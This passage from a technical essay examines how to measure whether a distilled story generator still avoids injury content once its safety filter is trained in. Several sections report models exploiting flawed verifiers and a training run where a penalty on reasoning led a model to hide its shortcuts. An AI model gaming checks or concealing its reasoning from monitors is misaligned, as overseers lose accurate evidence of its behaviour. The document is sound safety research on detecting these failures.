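Redwood scored a pair as a tie when both completions passed the filter. That shortcut would hide the main risk here, which is that the distilled generator's accepted completions come from a very different distribution, so people have to judge all the pairs. Human judgement is affordable because quality is an average and not a rare event. About 9,600 comparisons without ties would measure the preference rate to within one percentage point. At 33 cents each, they would cost around $3,200, although comparing two texts probably takes longer than labelling one.

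Comparing one completion from each generator is a weak test of variety, because a reader who sees "He looked out of the window" only once has no reason to object. It is better to show readers five completions of the same prompt from each generator and ask which set they prefer. Separately, readers can practise on labelled examples and then guess which set came from the filtered generator. If they guess no better than chance, any remaining differences are at least hard to see.

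### Violations too rare to sample

Direct sampling is practical for estimating average rates down to about one in a million, but not if the developer wants to estimate a rate that low for each of thousands of prompts, or if the target rate is closer to one in a billion. Several groups have worked on estimating these probabilities with fewer samples.

Importance sampling is the technique mentioned earlier of drawing outputs from a second model q that fails more often. The violation rate of π equals

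average over y drawn from q of [ (1 − b(y)) × π(y)/q(y) ].

If q writes some violation 1,000 times as often as π does, each appearance gets a weight of 1/1,000. The result is unbiased as long as q can produce every violation that π can. It is unreliable if q rarely produces some violation that is common under π, because most tests will miss that violation and the occasional test that catches it will give it a very large weight.

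*Estimating Tail Risks* describes how to make q by activation steering. The researchers subtract the model's average internal activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, then add the difference to its activations while it writes. To keep q close to the original model, they can mix the two models' next-token probabilities or return to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The paper also reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm those.

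Yang and colleagues train q with a method called Iterative Unalignment. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty that keeps the copy from concentrating on a few ways of producing it. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. Most of these events were the model writing a particular word, because they could then calculate accurate reference values from its next-token probabilities. For words with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

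An error of that size is tolerable if the estimate is far below the limit, such as one in a billion against a limit of one in a million. However, the training needs a smooth signal that points towards the whole event. If the signal ignores some kinds of violation, the estimate can leave them out without anything revealing the omission. Yang and colleagues tested a profanity classifier that only adds up a score for each word. A neural classifier that judges whole sentences would need a different signal.

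Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a second model altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. Start many texts from the same prompt, each with an equal weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. Let the original model extend every text by a few tokens.
3. Group texts that seem about equally likely to end in a violation.
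4. Give each group the same number of texts, by copying some and dropping others at random, and share the group's total weight among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those that violate the filter.

The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, but good groups make it less noisy. Liu and colleagues grouped texts by the model's internal activations at first, because a few opening words rarely show where a story is going, and by the classifier's score later.

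The new method was tested on a toxicity classifier and a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, a million direct samples put the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one version of the new method gave an average estimate of 1.29 per 100,000, while the steering method from *Estimating Tail Risks* averaged 1.67. The reference value rests on only 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter, so the comparison can't establish accuracy to a few per cent. Single runs of this version also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. In practice, the larger difference is that 14,336 direct samples would include no toxic stories 84% of the time, whereas this version returned an estimate of zero in 3% of runs.

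Its samples also remain useful if the developer changes the filter. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and recalculated the probability from the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the versions that grouped texts by activations were off by 1% to 2%, while two methods that had steered towards the original event were off by about 60%.

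*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first study of how often a random prompt leads a language model to a particular output when the model always picks its most probable token. It used models with one, two or four layers and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling over prompts did best. It adapts techniques for finding jailbreaks to estimate how common bad prompts are.

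Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and uses it to calculate how often the model would produce the rare output. This was less accurate, though still better than direct sampling, and it doesn't require finding a single failure. They remain interested in it for cases where finding a failure is infeasible, such as a model that misbehaves only when its input has a particular cryptographic property.

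Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens and that the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method raises a threshold in stages and multiplies the chances of passing from each stage to the next. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method could win because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a generator without a filter would have reason to prefer overestimates to underestimates, and should treat an estimate of exactly zero as a failed measurement.

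Importance sampling might make human testing cheaper too, although in 2022 Ziegler and colleagues thought random sampling was probably the only unbiased way to measure the filtered generator's failure rate. A developer could steer the base generator towards injuries, keep the completions that the classifier accepts, and pay people to label only those. Missed injuries should be much more common among them than 3 in 100,000, and weighting the results would correct for the steering. The experiments on steering used automatic judges, so its value with human labels is unknown. It would also work badly for injuries unlike the ones that the steering produces, which may well include a remark about a past life.

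## What a passed check leaves unproved: the classifier's errors after training

If a classifier accepts all 3 million outputs in a test, the developer knows that the distilled generator almost never produces what that classifier would reject, but not how many of those outputs people would call unsafe.

### Two kinds of unsafe output

The classifier rejects some unsafe outputs and accepts others, so the generator's total rate of unsafe outputs is

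(share that is unsafe and rejected) + (share that is unsafe and accepted).

The rejected share can't exceed the violation rate, which is easy to bound. The accepted share is the acceptance rate times the miss rate, so it is close to the miss rate when nearly all outputs pass.

Redwood's labellers put the filtered generator's miss rate, the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, at about 3 in 100,000. That estimate may not hold for a distilled generator, even one with almost no violations, because the labellers read the old generator's outputs. If the classifier is fixed, training the generator doesn't change which unsafe texts the classifier accepts, but it does change how often the generator writes each of them. A generator that always wrote "He looked out of the window" would have a violation rate of zero and a miss rate of zero. If it instead always wrote the past-life remark that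 all four of Redwood's classifiers accepted, its violation rate would still be zero, but its miss rate would be 100%.

### How far the miss rate can move

As before, let π_A be the distilled generator's distribution over accepted outputs. If no accepted output is more than R times as probable under π_A as under the filtered distribution g, adding up over the texts in M gives

π_A(M) = Σ π_A(y) ≤ R × Σ g(y) = R × g(M).

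The miss rate therefore rises at most R-fold. With R = 2, a rate of 3 in 100,000 becomes at most 6 in 100,000.

A developer cannot check this ratio for every possible text, but can easily check it for the generator's own samples. Let q be the share of accepted outputs whose ratio exceeds R. Even if people would judge all of those outputs unsafe, the miss rate is at most R × g(M) + q. Computing the ratio requires only the two models' log-probabilities and the prompt's acceptance rate Z. The developer can leave out Z by comparing π_A with the base generator a instead of g. The bound is then slightly looser but still valid, because g(y) is never smaller than a(y) for an accepted output.

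For example, suppose none of 3 million outputs, each from a different prompt, has a ratio above 3. Then q is below one in a million with 95% confidence. The interval for Redwood's first classifier went up to 7.0 misses in 100,000, so on the same kind of prompts the new miss rate would be at most about 21 in 100,000. Establishing that limit with new human labels would require labeling about 14,000 outputs and finding no injuries.

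The method works best for short texts, because small differences between the models add up from token to token. If the log-ratio at each token varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one 25-token sentence in 100,000 will have a ratio above 3. About 27% of 400-token replies will, which makes the bound useless at that length.

A small KL divergence promises much less than a small maximum ratio, because it is an average and rare outputs barely affect it. The worst case for a given reverse KL is a generator that multiplies the probability of every text in M by the same factor and scales everything else down slightly. If this moves the miss rate from m to m′, the divergence KL(π_A||g) is

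m′ log(m′/m) + (1 − m′) log[(1 − m′)/(1 − m)].

No generator with a miss rate of m′ can have a smaller reverse KL, because sorting outputs into two groups never increases a KL divergence. With m = 0.00003 and m′ = 0.0028, the calculation is:

- 0.0028 × log(0.0028/0.00003) = 0.0028 × 4.54 = 0.0127
- 0.9972 × log(0.9972/0.99997) = −0.0028

The sum is 0.0099 nats. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows about 2.8 unsafe outputs in 1,000, more than 90 times the original rate. The table gives the highest miss rate that each distance allows when the original rate is 3 in 100,000.

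| KL divergence between π_A and g | Limit from reverse KL, per 100,000 | Limit from forward KL, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 14 | 18 |
| 0.001 nats | 52 | 114 |
| 0.01 nats | 280 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 nats | 1,800 | 9,500 |

Forward KL gives the weaker guarantee because it averages over outputs of g, which almost never include a missed injury. At 0.633 nats, the distance GUARD reached on the "amazing" task, forward KL would allow a miss rate of 47%. To guarantee that the miss rate no more than doubles, the reverse KL would have to be about 0.00001 nats.

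### Why training might raise the miss rate

The optimum for a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty falls well within these limits, which are not forecasts. It keeps accepted outputs in the same proportions as under g, so its miss rate on each prompt equals the filtered generator's. Any increase in the miss rate must come from imperfect training or from something else in the reward.

Imperfect training can raise or lower the rate of injuries the classifier misses, because ordinary gradient steps favour whichever accepted outputs are already common. On most story prompts, those outputs are harmless, so missed injuries would become even rarer. On a fight scene where few completions are accepted and most of those contain missed injuries, such injuries would become more common.

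An additional reward is more worrying. Suppose the developer adds a score for exciting writing, and completions with missed injuries score 0.5 higher on it than other accepted completions. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies their odds relative to those other completions by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The miss rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 440 in 100,000, and no test against the classifier would reveal the increase. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the general point that training can favour undetected violations when breaking a rule adds more reward than an imperfect monitor's penalties remove.

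### Evidence from overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The "true" score, from the large model, first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

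One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), and the improvement disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The best-of-n formula passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it also fitted the results at 60,000.

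The fall in the true score suggests that the smaller reward model makes systematic errors of a kind that optimisation makes more common. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for high noise, but the true score would still rise.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true score.

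These experiments optimised a graded score, where higher is always better. A pass/fail filter gives no extra reward once an output passes, so it should produce less of this effect. At an acceptance rate of 0.7, the filtered generator is also only 0.36 nats from the base generator, while best-of-1,000 sampling is about 6 nats away. But on a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01, the filter alone moves the distribution 4.6 nats.

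*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) used a task for which a program could calculate the true score exactly. A language model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided it. The program could determine which features mattered in each of 124,416 situations. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers, for 150 steps each, while the program scored every output in the background.

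One flawed verifier checked only that the named features were enough to settle the decision, and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. By the end of training, it gave the model a score of 0.940, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, and the model was naming as many as eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

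Other flaws did less harm. A language model acting as judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher in 9% of test pairs and slightly underrated explanations on average. The model trained on its verdicts reached a true score of 0.865 in a single run, level with exact training. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, overrating again did more damage, but the ratio was too uncertain to estimate precisely. The flawed verifier from the main example did damage in all ten repeat runs, although much less than before.

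This difference matters for safety filters because a classifier misses an injury by overrating the output. Its average error can hide these overratings. Redwood's classifier was far too strict on average, but it still overrated the injuries it missed. How much such errors matter depends on whether the generator can learn to write the outputs that the classifier overrates.

### A penalty that changed the words

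Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related failure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

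If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts roughly as much throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause.

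A model's reasoning can help reveal misbehaviour when training does not target that reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a language model reading another model's reasoning could catch it exploiting flaws in its coding tasks, often far better than by watching only its actions and outputs. The Google run shows how a penalty can make this evidence less reliable.

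A distilled story generator's classifier, by contrast, reads the story itself, so the generator can't hide an injury from the classifier and still describe it to the reader. It could only get an injury past the classifier if the classifier failed to recognise it.

Such texts exist, and they aren't all subtle. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* includes a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, about half the threshold for rejection. A team member spent around 40 minutes constructing it and could write the completion as well as the prompt, so the generator would hardly ever produce it by chance.

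We therefore learn nothing about texts like this one from random tests of the old generator or from a small KL divergence after training. If a text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under g, the new generator can still write it about 17 times in 100,000 with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. The ratio check would detect the change as soon as the text appeared in a sample.

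These experiments show that optimisation can find a judge's errors while the judge's scores keep improving. It is still unknown how much this happens with a pass/fail filter and a strong pull towards g. None of the experiments measured whether a miss rate of a few in 100,000 rises when a developer distils a safety filter.

### Staying close to the filtered distribution

Staying close to g limits the damage from the classifier's errors, even if nobody knows what those errors are. The usual tool is a KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the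 KL divergence small, as we would expect from the table of limits.

A developer who relies on distance must also decide how much is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of outputs. The largest useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats. In their model, an output's true quality is a draw from a normal distribution, and M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs. The best of 2M draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so extra comparisons soon bring little improvement. Formulas of this kind closely fitted the results of tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the rule concerns average quality,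 and a budget that is safe for the average may still allow a large rise in rare failures.

A direct cap on the ratio gives a stronger guarantee. After the distilled generator writes an output, the system computes that output's probability under the base generator. If the output was more than R times as likely under the distilled generator, the system discards it and tries again. Suppose this check discards a share q of the accepted outputs on a prompt. The probabilities of the remaining outputs then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − q), so the miss rate on that prompt is at most R/(1 − q) times what it was under the filtered generator. In the earlier example of 400-token replies, with R = 3 and q = 27%, the miss rate can rise at most 4.1-fold.

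This brings back some of the resampling that distillation was supposed to remove, though at q = 27% the loop needs only about 1.4 tries on average. The base generator also has to read every output, but a language model can read a finished text much faster than it can write one. The quasi-rejection sampling that Kim and colleagues tested enforces a similar cap more gradually. Except by luck, neither method can bring the miss rate below the rate that the classifier's errors produce under g. Neither method works for a model that other people run without the check.

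### A second classifier kept out of training

As another safeguard, the developer can train a second classifier and never use it in the reward. The developer then runs it on outputs that the original classifier accepted, from both the filtered generator and the distilled one. If the second classifier flags a larger share of the distilled generator's outputs, training may have moved that generator towards the original classifier's errors.

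Suppose the second classifier flags half of the missed injuries and 1% of harmless outputs. At a miss rate of 3 in 100,000, it flags about 1.00% of accepted outputs. If training has raised the miss rate to 300 in 100,000, it flags about 1.15%, and 100,000 outputs from each generator are enough to detect the difference. Human readers can then examine the flagged outputs, about 13% of which will contain an injury, compared with 0.3% of all accepted outputs. A rise from 3 to only 9 in 100,000 would be much harder to detect, because it changes the share flagged by 0.003 percentage points, and a harmless change in writing style could easily have a larger effect. Even weak evidence of such a rise would take nearly 90 million outputs from each generator.

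The test also depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. Redwood's four classifiers missed injuries nine times in total, but on only four different completions. If their errors had been independent, any two of them would have missed the same completion in only about one such test in several hundred. All four had the same architecture and were trained on largely the same labelled data. A useful second classifier should therefore have different training data, different labellers and preferably a different underlying model.

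Even then, its verdicts need interpretation. The two outside judges in the Qwen team's experiment disagreed widely about how many of the same generator's replies were unsafe. A combined score can also hide a problem that is visible in its components. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that named too many features had the highest overall score, because the score rewarded it for leaving nothing out. That model's precision, the share of named features that mattered, was tied for the lowest.

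Developers can also weaken a held-out classifier as a test without training on it. If they produce 20 versions of a generator and release the one the classifier flags least, they have begun to optimise against it. This selection is much weaker than training, but it is a reason to reserve another test for the version they choose.

### The no-free-lunch argument

As Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's 2021 post, a developer could build any method of finding the classifier's mistakes into the classifier itself. The developer could add the second classifier in the example to the filter, which would halve the miss rate and reject 1% more of the harmless outputs. The developer would then need another way to find the injuries that both classifiers miss.

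Shlegeris allowed an exception for outputs just inside the threshold, because any threshold will have some. He also noted that running several models on every output would be too slow for a deployed system, although a developer might train one model to imitate them. Slow checks are therefore still useful in testing, because a person can spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 test outputs but not on each of a million outputs a day.

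The argument also concerns identifying individual outputs, while some tests compare whole populations. A rise in flags from 1.00% to 1.15% is good evidence that the generator has changed, even though 87% of the flagged outputs are harmless. A filter that judges one output at a time cannot use that rise.

A developer can get both benefits from the second classifier by adding it to the filter that checks outputs during deployment but leaving it out of the training reward. The second classifier then blocks some of the errors that training has made more common, and the share of outputs it rejects still shows whether the generator has drifted. It can't show how many unsafe outputs get past both classifiers, so people have to estimate that number.

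Correcting a classifier's known mistakes through further training is also harder than the argument implies. Redwood trained its last classifier on thousands of texts that contractors had rewritten to fool earlier versions. The classifier gave more than 99% of similar texts held back from training less than a 50% chance of containing an injury, although labellers had found injuries in 79% of the texts used for training. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Redwood concluded that it should have updated the classifier much more often, with smaller batches of new examples.

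### Where to spend human labels

Only human labels on the new generator's accepted outputs measure its miss rate directly, and they are expensive, so it matters which outputs people read. Shlegeris gave the example of a filter that accepts any output the classifier rates at least 99% likely to be safe. If the classifier is calibrated, 0.9% of the outputs it rates 99.1% likely to be safe are unsafe, which is nine times the 0.1% rate among outputs it rates 99.9% likely to be safe.

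Reading outputs near the threshold is a good way to find errors for retraining the classifier, but it saves less labeling when the aim is to measure the miss rate. Suppose 10% of accepted outputs are close to the threshold and contain 20 misses per 100,000, while the other 90% contain one per 100,000. The overall miss rate is 2.9 per 100,000, and almost a third of the misses are far from the threshold, so reading only the borderline outputs would leave them out. The most efficient plan puts about a third of the labels near the threshold and the rest elsewhere, then weights each group by its share of the output. It reaches the same accuracy as random sampling with about 37% fewer labels.

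After training, even the classifier's calibration is doubtful. If the generator has learned to describe injuries in ways that the classifier confidently accepts, most of the injuries the classifier misses will score far from the threshold. The developer should therefore label some outputs at every score, including those the classifier rates safest.

Statistical methods can also combine a few human labels with a large number of classifier scores. Let s(y) be a second classifier's estimate of the probability that an accepted output is unsafe, and let c(y) be 1 if people judge it unsafe and 0 otherwise. The developer scores a large set of outputs, has people label a small random sample, and computes

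average of s(y) over the large set + average of [c(y) − s(y)] over the labelled sample.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased even when the classifier's scores are bad, as long as the labelled outputs come from the new generator. Good scores reduce the noise, because the labels are then needed only to measure the classifier's remaining errors.

But for rare failures, the savings can be tiny. The second classifier from the earlier example flags half of the misses and 1% of harmless outputs. Even the best weighting of its flags reduces the variance by less than 0.1%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. A better plan is to have people read a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones and correct for this with weights, which takes about 40% fewer labels than random sampling. If the classifier caught 95% of the misses instead of half, this plan would take about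 a tenth as many labels as random sampling.

Most of the remaining effort goes into the outputs that no classifier flags. In the example, injuries that both classifiers miss occur 1.5 times in 100,000. To rule out a higher rate, the developer must label about 200,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no injuries. Having millions of classifier scores doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.
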